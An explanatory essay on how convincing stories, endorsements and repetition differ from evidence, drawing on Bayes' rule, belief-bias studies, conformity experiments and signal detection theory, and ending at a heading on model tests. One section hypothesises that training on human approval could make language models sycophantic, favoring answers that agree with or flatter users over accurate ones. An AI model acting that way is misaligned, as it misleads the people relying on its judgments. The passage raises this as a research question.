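# Narrative appeal and evidential support in language model reasoning

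## When a convincing story is not evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, and their developers then tune them on human approval. People now ask them whether a treatment works, whether an argument holds up and which of two sources to trust. People often get such questions wrong themselves because a vivid or widely endorsed account persuades them even when the vividness and endorsements have no bearing on the truth. Experiments can test whether language models have picked up the same habit, but only if researchers distinguish evidential support from narrative appeal. Evidential support is how much a piece of information should change the probability of a claim. Narrative appeal is whatever makes an account convincing as a story (coherence, vividness, emotion, a named person), whether or not it bears on the truth.

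Suppose a company sells a new drug for chronic back pain. On its website, a patient says that she could not lift her daughter for four years, and that a week into the treatment she picked the child up without thinking about it. The page also links to a controlled trial that compared patients given the drug with patients given a dummy pill. Most readers will remember the patient's story, but the trial should change their view of the drug much more, for a reason that a single line of probability theory can explain.

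### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes how new information should change the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the information = odds before the information × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the information is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the information should not change one's confidence in the claim.

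In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives the drug a 20% chance of working before opening the website. If the drug works, the company has a 95% chance of finding a patient with a moving story. If the drug is useless, the chance is still 90%, because back pain comes and goes, some people improve on any treatment, and the website needs only one of them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the story raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.26 and the probability from 20% to about 21%. The trial had an 80% chance of a favorable result if the drug works and a 10% chance if it does not, so a favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 8. It raises the odds from 0.25 to 2 and the probability from 20% to about 67%.

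It would take 39 independent testimonials of this kind to match the trial as evidence, and testimonials picked by one marketing department are not independent.

The mother's story feels like strong evidence because there is a 95% chance of hearing it if the drug worked. That figure is correct, but there is also a 90% chance of hearing the same story if the drug did nothing. The story's emotional force isn't part of the calculation, and would matter only if effective drugs produced more moving stories than useless ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence", and the only other thing that matters is how plausible the competing hypotheses were beforehand.

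### The Linda problem

Adding detail to an account can make it more convincing but less probable, whereas a weak testimonial does not make the claim it supports less probable.

The classic demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983). They described an invented woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

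Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a teller, and a 90% chance that a teller like her is an active feminist, the probability that she is both is 4.5%. Under the conjunction rule, the probability of A and B together is never higher than the probability of B alone.

The students seem to have judged by resemblance. In another version with eight statements about Linda, some people ranked the statements by probability and others by how well Linda fitted the typical member of each group, and the average rankings correlated at 0.98. The sketch of Linda produced the error, since almost everyone obeyed the rule when the researchers dropped it and introduced her only as a 31-year-old woman.

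Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. They had people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which doesn't invite that contrast, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. When the short statement was changed to say that Linda is a teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57% still got it wrong. When people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. The error fell to a minority, 36%, only among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. One participant accepted the rule but objected, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

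A more interesting defense of the students is that people may be judging, and judging well, which statement the sketch favors when they are asked which is more probable. Suppose a fifth of female bank tellers are active feminists, and the sketch of Linda would fit 30% of those and 5% of the other tellers. It would then fit 10% of tellers overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller". If Linda is a teller, the sketch raises the probability that she is a feminist from 20% to 60%. However well the sketch fits, that probability can't exceed 100%, so "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller".

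Tversky and Kahneman allowed that this explanation might have some plausibility for Linda, but pointed to a case where it makes no sense. In 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final, and to rank some possible outcomes by probability. 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". The respondents could not have been judging how probable it was that Borg would reach the final given its result.

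*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) raises a different doubt. Participants know very little about Linda, and the experimenters might know more. On that view, a person who takes the mention of feminism as a hint is learning something from the question. This may well explain some of the answers, but it is harder to apply to a dice game from the original paper. Players chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. The extra green made the sequence look more like the die but less likely to turn up. Among the 125 people who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

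The clearest examples of narrative appeal are cases in which the added detail supplies a cause. Of 115 students asked about a man drawn at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error fell to 29% when the age belonged to a different, unrelated man. The two facts were as probable as before, but the age no longer helped explain the heart attack. Expertise did not prevent the error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group, most of them professional analysts, put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year at 0.14% on average. Another group, asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break, gave an average of 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a lawyer who adds a guessed motive may make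 a case more convincing by making it more coherent, although the guess can only lower its probability.

This doesn't mean that people violate the conjunction rule most of the time. The psychologists designed these problems to provoke the error, and small changes of wording could greatly reduce it. When asked what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% of respondents broke the rule. When asked how many out of 100 men, 25% did. Still, *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), a study of number sense and probability judgment, cites replications of the error across a range of populations and tasks.

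### Validity and plausibility

Bayes' rule deals with evidence that makes a claim more or less probable. Some arguments aim higher and try to prove their conclusion outright. There, too, it is possible to mistake a believable result for a well-supported one. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use this syllogism (an argument with two premises and a conclusion):

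All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The argument "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and if every canine were both a cat and a dog, some dogs would have to be cats (assuming there are any canines). A statement is plausible to the extent that it fits what one already believes about the world, and "some dogs are cats" does not fit at all. Replacing "canines" with "labradors" and "cats" with "canines" gives "All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, therefore some dogs are canines." This argument has the same form and is also valid, but everyone accepts its conclusion.

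This makes logic a convenient place to look for the influence of content. A researcher can keep an argument's form fixed, change its subject, and see whether performance changes. Such a change is called a content effect. The best known is belief bias, the tendency to judge believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid, which psychologists have documented in people for decades. In a logic test, belief bias is clearly an error, because the only question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Outside logic tests, it is less clear whether letting beliefs influence a judgment is a mistake.

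### When stories and endorsements are evidence

A good reasoner considers plausibility, because Bayes' rule starts from prior odds and plausibility helps set them. A doctor weighing two diagnoses should consider how common each disease is among patients like this one. A scientist may fairly ask whether a hypothesis has a reasonable causal mechanism or was patched together to fit the data. It is not biased to ask for stronger evidence for extraordinary claims, because they start from lower odds.

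It can be hard to tell whether someone has used a prior properly. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021), in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, had 87 undergraduates read two invented news articles about ways to improve learning, each reporting a deliberately flawed study. The students rated the evidence for tidy classrooms as weaker than the evidence for exercising while studying (2.60 against 3.29 on a five-point scale), but said they were more likely to adopt the tidy classroom (3.87 against 3.25). The researchers concluded that prior beliefs had counted for more than the quality of the evidence. That describes the result correctly, but relying on prior beliefs here was not clearly a mistake. A worthless study has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change readers' beliefs, and these readers probably favored tidiness already. However, the question asked what they would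 do "based on this study", which counts against them. Counting plausibility twice, once as a prior and again as a reason to think the study sound, would clearly have been an error, but on average the students did not rate the study of the more plausible intervention higher.

Coherence also counts as evidence only some of the time. A known fact supports an explanation when it would be likely under that explanation and unlikely under its rivals. Suppose a robbery suspect owns the type of gun that was used and deposited a large sum the next day. The theory that he did it gains support from fitting both facts, but only if somebody has established them. A theory gains nothing from fitting details that its own author made up, just as a novel's coherence is no evidence that its events happened.

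A social approval cue is a sign that others accept a claim, such as majority agreement, an authority's endorsement, or the stated opinion of the person asking. Such a cue can be excellent evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, because they could have told so many different false stories that they are unlikely to agree on one by chance. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so three witnesses with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, the same as the drug trial.

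This result depends on two conditions. Each witness must be at least slightly informative, and the reports must be independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report gives no further clue to what another will be. If three people are all repeating the same neighbor, their agreement adds little or nothing to what the neighbor said. And if each report alone has a ratio of 1, any number of independent reports together also has a ratio of 1, because 1 × 1 × 1 is still 1. The philosopher Laurence BonJour held, to the contrary, that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a claim even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the proof against him, which Michael Huemer first gave in 1997 and Erik Olsson generalized in 2002. Huemer later came to doubt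 that the proof states its conditions correctly, but its definition of independence is still the usual one.

So a reasoner can let plausibility, coherence or endorsement affect a judgment without making an error. The error is giving them the wrong weight, such as by treating the testimonial as if its ratio were 8, or a thousand reposts as a thousand witnesses. To detect this error, a researcher can change one feature of the evidence while holding the rest fixed, measure how far the judgment moves (the cue influence), and compare that with how far it should have moved.

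### Discriminability and criterion

A simple score can mislead even when the right answers are known. Someone who accepts every argument will get every valid argument right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test that shows only faces the participant has already seen. A person with total amnesia who always answers "yes" would score 100%. A fair test of reasoning needs both valid and invalid arguments, and two numbers to describe the result.

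Let H be the rate at which a judge accepts correct items and F the rate at which the same judge accepts incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint sounds and lights, assumes that each item leaves an impression of some strength, that correct items leave a stronger impression on average, and that the judge accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

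d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, measures how well the judge tells correct items from incorrect ones, and is 0 when the judge can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how readily the judge accepts any item, correct or not. A c of 0 is neutral, and a lower value means the judge accepts items more readily.

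A cautious judge with H = 0.69 and F = 0.31 and an easygoing one with H = 0.84 and F = 0.50 are equally good at telling correct items from incorrect ones. For the cautious judge, z(H) is about 0.50 and z(F) about −0.50, which gives a d′ of 0.99 and a c of 0. For the easygoing judge, z(H) is about 0.99 and z(F) is 0, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.50. The judges differ only in how readily they accept an item, but percentage scores can make this look like a difference in skill. The easygoing judge scores higher on correct items alone (84% to 69%), while the cautious judge scores higher on an equal mix of correct and incorrect items (69% to 67%).

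Suppose these are the same judge before and after a researcher rewrites a set of arguments to make their conclusions believable. The rewriting has made the judge more willing to accept any argument, without changing the judge's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Appeal can also lower d′, which makes good and bad arguments harder to tell apart. The two effects call for different remedies, and a researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone which has occurred.

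Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the judge's readiness to say yes only if the impressions from correct and incorrect items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers can check this with confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers alone. When H is 1 or F is 0, as often can happen with easy questions, z becomes infinite, and the researcher has to apply a small correction before using the formulas.

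### The two stages of training

A language model lacks the personal motives that might lead someone to favor a convincing story over evidence. People usually suspect that models do this because of how they are made. Developers make them in two broad stages.

Developers first train the model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. At each point in the text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next one more probable. In post-training, people or automated graders rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that rate well more common.

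The hypothesis is that each stage of training could teach a model to treat a claim's appeal as support for it. Human writing is full of persuasive testimonials and of arguments that readers accept because they like the conclusion, and a model that predicts such writing well may come to reason in the same way. Human raters cannot check every answer, and if they reward answers that sound convincing or agree with them, training will favor those qualities. Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

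The guess is reasonable, but the same training also works against the effect. Models learn from statistics textbooks, referee reports and many explanations of the Linda problem, and raters and automated graders can reward correct answers too. Researchers can test the guess. If text prediction causes the effect, models with no post-training should already show it, and if human approval causes it, it should grow once post-training begins.

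## Experiments on people: belief bias, anecdotes and social pressure

If language models learn from human writing to mistake narrative appeal for evidential support, people must make this mistake often enough for it to show in their writing. Psychologists have tested for this mistake in several ways, most cleanly with logic problems.

### Belief bias

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates in Plymouth, England, four short passages written like newspaper articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a conclusion necessarily followed from them. One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some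 addictive things are not cigarettes, although everybody knows that to be true. (Both premises would hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes.)

If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" trade places in the premises, the believable conclusion follows and the unbelievable one doesn't. The researchers could therefore attach each conclusion to a valid argument and to an invalid one, and count how often students accepted it. They ran the experiment three times, with these acceptance rates:

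| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. In the second, some students saw the premises without a passage, some thought aloud and some did not have to explain themselves, but the pattern was similar in every group. For the third, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* gives this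 error rate as 90%, but only the first and smallest experiment supports a figure that high.

Belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones, and Evans and his coauthors offered several explanations. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and examine the argument only when they disagree. Or they may examine every argument but misunderstand what "necessarily follows" requires, and so rely on their beliefs when the premises allow a conclusion without proving it. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call these explanations selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Another possibility is that the materials were unbalanced. Raters put the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so the believable conclusions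 may have encouraged acceptance more strongly than the unbelievable ones encouraged rejection.

In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 students who explained their answers accepted the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion. Of those 29, 24 mentioned both premises in their explanations, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. The students who accepted the argument seem to have been more likely to work from its premises, though some students may have decided first and found reasons afterward.

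### Reasoning or readiness to accept

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether believing a conclusion makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones (lower discriminability) or only more willing to accept arguments (a lower criterion). In the third Plymouth experiment, students accepted valid arguments 47 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but only 24 points more often when they were believable. Many researchers interpret a smaller gap as worse reasoning.

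That reading is unreliable, because the gap also shrinks when a judge becomes more willing to accept everything. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the criterion drops to −1.5, the same judge accepts 98% and 84%, a gap of 14 points, with no loss of skill.

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tried to separate belief's effect on reasoning from its effect on guessing. In their model, a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses, and belief can influence both steps. They reanalysed 22 studies and found that ordinary acceptance rates contain too little information to choose between theories of belief bias. The results of their own experiments, which had extra conditions, still fitted the view that belief affects reasoning.

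Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, came to the opposite conclusion. They asked people how confident they were in each answer and used the ratings to calculate acceptance rates at several levels of strictness, first counting only very confident acceptances, then adding less confident ones. Plotting the rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid ones gives a line called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Believable and unbelievable arguments should fall on different lines if belief lowers discriminability, but at different points on the same line if it only changes the criterion. The researchers found that both kinds fell on the same curved line, and concluded that the apparent difference in accuracy came from using a measure that is valid only if the line is straight.

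Critics reanalyzed the data and disagreed, arguing among other things that the line might well be straight for plain yes-or-no answers. They also pointed out that a single curve could also mean that people keep the same criterion throughout and that a believable conclusion makes any argument, valid or not, feel stronger. To test this, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, showed 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments simply felt stronger, each group would adjust its criterion to its own materials, and the two groups would accept about the same share of arguments. The students who saw only believable conclusions accepted more, which favors a shift in the criterion. But the test assumes that people adjust to their materials in this way, and they may not, because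 students can recognize an absurd conclusion without seeing a sensible one for comparison.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest analysis. It combined 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people, and allowed for differences between people and between problems. Discriminability was practically the same for believable conclusions (0.62) and unbelievable ones (0.67). The spread of impressions was also about the same for valid and invalid arguments, so d′ is a fair measure even where researchers have only yes-or-no answers.

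An average of zero can hide differences between people. In one of the studies, 182 participants had also taken a short test with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The 111 who got at least one question right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who got none right, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. So the better reasoners were less accurate when a conclusion was believable, while the weaker ones had low accuracy for both kinds. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites similar results for people of higher ability, and for complex problems with no time limit.

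Applying the d′ formula to the Plymouth percentages gives 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones in the first experiment, 0.7 and 1.4 in the second, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. These figures suggest that belief impairs reasoning, but they come from few answers per person, pooled across people who may reason differently, and Trippas and colleagues found that pooling distorts this kind of analysis. The shift in the criterion is well established. A loss of discriminability seems real for some people on some problems, but it isn't the general rule that the early theories were meant to explain.

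*When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that belief bias is an average over people who answer by logic and people who answer by belief. The third Plymouth experiment is evidence against a fixed division between them. Each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 also accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

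### The selection task

Content also affects performance in the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other" is true. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The 3 doesn't need turning over because the rule allows any letter behind it. When Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the answers of 128 people in 1970, only 4% had chosen correctly, while 46% had made the most common choice, A and 3.

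People do far better on some everyday versions. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for four people: one drinking beer, one drinking Coke, one aged 16 and one aged 22. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved a version with letters and numbers.

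A familiar subject isn't enough to produce this improvement. Griggs and Cox also tried a rule linking travel destinations to means of transport, which had helped British students a decade earlier but did not help the Americans. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak got a large improvement with a rule that had hardly any content. Their rule was that anyone who wants to take "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", and 61% of people solved the task with it, against 19% with an ordinary abstract rule. The rule seems to help because it grants a permission, which prompts people to look for cheats.

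The selection task is weaker evidence of a content effect than the syllogisms, because its two versions differ in the job people are given as well as in content. In the drinking version, a police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people breaking it, whereas in the version with letters and numbers, people have to check whether the rule is true. People may also read the abstract rule differently from the experimenter. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) built a mathematical model of all 16 possible selections, in which some people take "if" to mean "if and only if", which makes every card relevant.

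Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the popular wrong answer to Wason's task is a sensible way to gather evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether a rare berry makes people ill. Asking sick people what they ate is more informative than asking healthy people, because hardly any of the healthy people will have eaten the berry. The sick people correspond to the 3 card, and the healthy ones to the 7. This is a persuasive account of everyday inquiry, but Wason's task is about four particular cards, and for those the logical answer is right. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues make a related argument about belief bias in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities*. They argue that if reasoning is a matter of probabilities, logic and belief need not be treated as opposed.

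### Stories in the jury room

Unlike people solving a logic problem, jurors have to assemble their premises from testimony that is incomplete and out of order. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed in the 1980s that jurors do this by building a story. In their account, a juror first arranges the testimony into a chain of causes and effects, filling gaps with general knowledge about how people behave. The juror then learns from the judge what each possible verdict means and picks the one that best fits the story. Confidence in the verdict depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, and whether another story would work equally well.

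In a study reported in 1986, Pennington and Hastie showed people who had been called for jury service a film of a reenacted murder trial and asked them to talk through their verdicts. Only 55% of the events the jurors mentioned came from the testimony. They had inferred the rest, including the defendant's goals and state of mind. As in the Linda problem, each inference lowers the probability that the whole story is true.

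The interviews did not show whether the stories produced the verdicts or merely justified them, so in 1988 the researchers published an experiment that changed only the order of the evidence. They gave 130 students a summary of a murder case, with the prosecution's evidence either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified (witness order). They varied the defense's evidence in the same way, independently. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the students found the defendant guilty of murder. When only the defense's was, 31% did. When both sides' evidence was in the same order, 59% did for story order and 63% for witness order.

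Every student had the same facts, and rearranging facts does not change their combined likelihood ratio, so a difference of 47 percentage points is a very large effect of presentation. It is less clear which students misjudged the case, because testimony in witness order is difficult to follow. Some students may have missed real connections in it, in which case the story order helped them give one side's evidence its proper weight. A verdict also depends on how much doubt a student considers reasonable, so the percentages do not show how far the students' beliefs about what happened moved.

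### Absorption in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story, which they called transportation, affects readers. They measured it with a questionnaire on matters such as how vividly readers pictured the events and whether their minds wandered. In experiments published in 2000, students read a story in which a psychiatric patient on a day pass stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported more absorption were more likely to agree with beliefs that fitted the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In a second experiment, the more absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made little difference.

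That last result looks most like an error, since an invented murder is no evidence about how often patients commit real ones. However, most of these findings are correlations. People who already fear psychiatric patients might find such a story more gripping, in which case the belief would cause the absorption. Green and Brock addressed this in a final experiment with 258 people, using reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs that fitted the story weakened too. This is better evidence that absorption affects belief, although instructions that make people read less attentively may change more than absorption.

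Stories might persuade because absorbed readers argue back less. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive*, cite several studies in which people who read a story produced fewer counterarguments than people who read the same case presented in another form. But they point out that most of the stories in this research are one-sided and emotional, so a story's effect may come from what it includes and leaves out.

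Their own experiment gave 1,309 people the same facts about a fictional new drug, either as a bullet-point list or as a journalist's account of looking into it for a friend with the disease. The account avoided strong emotion and covered both benefits and risks. Readers found it slightly more engaging than the list and remembered slightly more of it, but did not rate it as more persuasive. They were a little more opposed to licensing the drug than people who read the list (by 0.18 standard deviations), though the researchers suspected that subtle differences in wording had made the risks more noticeable. A story without emotion or slant seems to have little persuasive power, at least on a subject where readers start with no opinion.

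### Anecdotes and statistics

Outside the laboratory, people often have to weigh an anecdote against a statistic. Researchers have compared how persuasive the two are many times, and for years the results conflicted. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) reports that some reviews found stories more persuasive, while another meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found statistics more persuasive.

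Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and concluded that whether anecdotes or statistics have more influence depends on how emotionally involved the audience is. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue was a severe threat, concerned health or affected the reader personally, while statistics had more when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the outcome affected other people. If this is right, people rely on anecdotes most when a mistake would harm them most.

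Clark and her coauthors describe another way to reconcile the results, by looking at what each study measured. Statistics do more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories do more to change intentions. A belief is an estimate of what is true, such as how well a drug works, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far evidence should change it. An attitude is how favorably someone regards a thing, and an intention is what the person plans to do about it. Attitudes and intentions depend partly on values. A patient who reads a frightening story and decides against an operation may still believe what the surgeon said about the success rate. She may have learned how much the bad outcome matters to her, in which case her decision would not show that she reasoned poorly about probabilities.

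Testing whether people give a message the right weight requires a case in which the right weight is known. Knowing which kind of message persuades more people is not enough, even for beliefs. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable case. Participants were told about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in that trial who had no side effects but whose headaches had continued, and who was frustrated that she couldn't play with her daughter. The statistic already counted Jamie among the 127 patients the treatment had failed to help. Once a reader knows the trial's result, learning that one of those patients exists has a likelihood ratio of 1.

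Jamie's story still lowered people's ratings of how effective the injections were, along with their willingness to try them or give them to a child. The first two experiments had 431 people each. In the first, a story about a patient whose headaches had improved had no effect beyond that of the statistic. In the second, the researchers stated the failure rate outright and gave some participants both a good and a bad story, but the good story did not reliably cancel the bad one. In the third experiment, some of the 1,539 participants saw a picture of 100 figures, colored to show successes and failures, with one of the failures circled as the patient in the story. The picture raised ratings of effectiveness but did not reduce the story's negative effect, which was larger than the picture's positive one (1.49 against 1.02 on the scale of the statistical model).

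The effectiveness ratings matter most here because they measure belief. The effect on willingness to try the injections was less consistent, and in the second experiment it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If stories worked mainly on intentions, we would expect the effect on willingness to be the more consistent of the two.

One objection is that people expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, so participants may have taken the choice of a failed patient as a hint that something was wrong with the treatment. Line and her coauthors replied that the good story would then have had an effect too. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because readers told that 87.3% of patients improved would expect a success and find the choice of a failure more surprising. In a fourth experiment, with 1,408 people, the researchers put the anecdote before detailed information about real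 treatments and tests in reproductive health. The effect on ratings of effectiveness was much smaller and only just distinguishable from zero. Those anecdotes also described side effects, so they were not as plainly redundant as Jamie's.

Anecdotes do not always have an effect. Michal and colleagues added a supporting story to some of their articles about flawed education studies. Students rated the evidence at 2.99 out of 5 with a story and 2.79 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance among 87 people. They were almost equally willing to adopt the methods in both cases. The story was favorable, like the one that made no difference in the headache experiments. Anecdotes seem to have the most effect when they describe a failure that the statistics had made easy to overlook.

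### Majorities

A claim can also gain acceptance because other people endorse it. In experiments from the early 1950s, Solomon Asch put a student in a group of strangers who were secretly working for him. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, all the others gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Across 123 students, about 37% of the answers on those rounds went along with the group, though about a quarter of the students never gave in.

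Asch recorded what people said in front of others, which could differ from what they believed. When he interviewed the students afterward, some said they had decided the group must be right. Others had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these motives informational and normative influence, of which only the first concerns evidence. They found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously, but still conformed to some extent.

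Yielding to informational influence was not obviously irrational either. If people misjudge such lines 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that three people all misjudge the same line is one in a million. A student who thought the others were honest had a strong reason to doubt what he saw. The answers misled him because Asch had scripted them, so they were not independent.

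One person giving the wrong answer had almost no influence. Two produced errors on 14% of the rounds and three on 32%, but adding more people made little difference. If their answers had been independent, each additional person would have added evidence. The students may have suspected that the others were copying one another, or they may have been responding to the discomfort of being alone, which does not grow in proportion to the size of the group. David Wilder found in 1977 that two separate pairs of people were more persuasive than a single group of four, which suggests that people pay some attention to independence when they can see it.

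Michal and colleagues cite research in which poor scientific claims were more persuasive when they had more Facebook "likes". Social media users usually can't see why other people liked a claim. A like might come from someone who checked the claim, or from someone who saw that it already had a thousand likes.

### Repetition

A claim can seem widely accepted merely because it is familiar. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely various trivia statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings of statements that appeared only once stayed about level. The students were rating truth directly, so this is a change in belief, though a modest one.

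Many later experiments have found the same thing, and knowing the facts does not reliably protect people from the effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. People appear to judge truth partly by how easily a statement comes to mind, and repetition makes that easier.

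Believing a statement more after hearing it repeatedly may be reasonable in ordinary life, since the repetitions may come from several independent sources. In the experiments, the researchers repeated true and false statements equally often, so repetition was not evidence of truth (its likelihood ratio was 1), but the participants had no way of knowing that. In 2018 Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that a single earlier exposure made false news headlines seem more accurate, but repetition did not have this effect on a claim as implausible as the earth being a perfect square.

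## Logic tests in which believable content competes with validity

Researchers have given language models the same kind of test that the Plymouth students took, with the same four kinds of problem. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
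|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same invalid form, since many things besides flowers need water and many things besides insects need oxygen. Someone who judged by belief alone would be right about the robins and the mice and wrong about the whales and the roses. Belief bias therefore appears as lower accuracy on problems where belief and logic conflict.

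### People and models on three tasks

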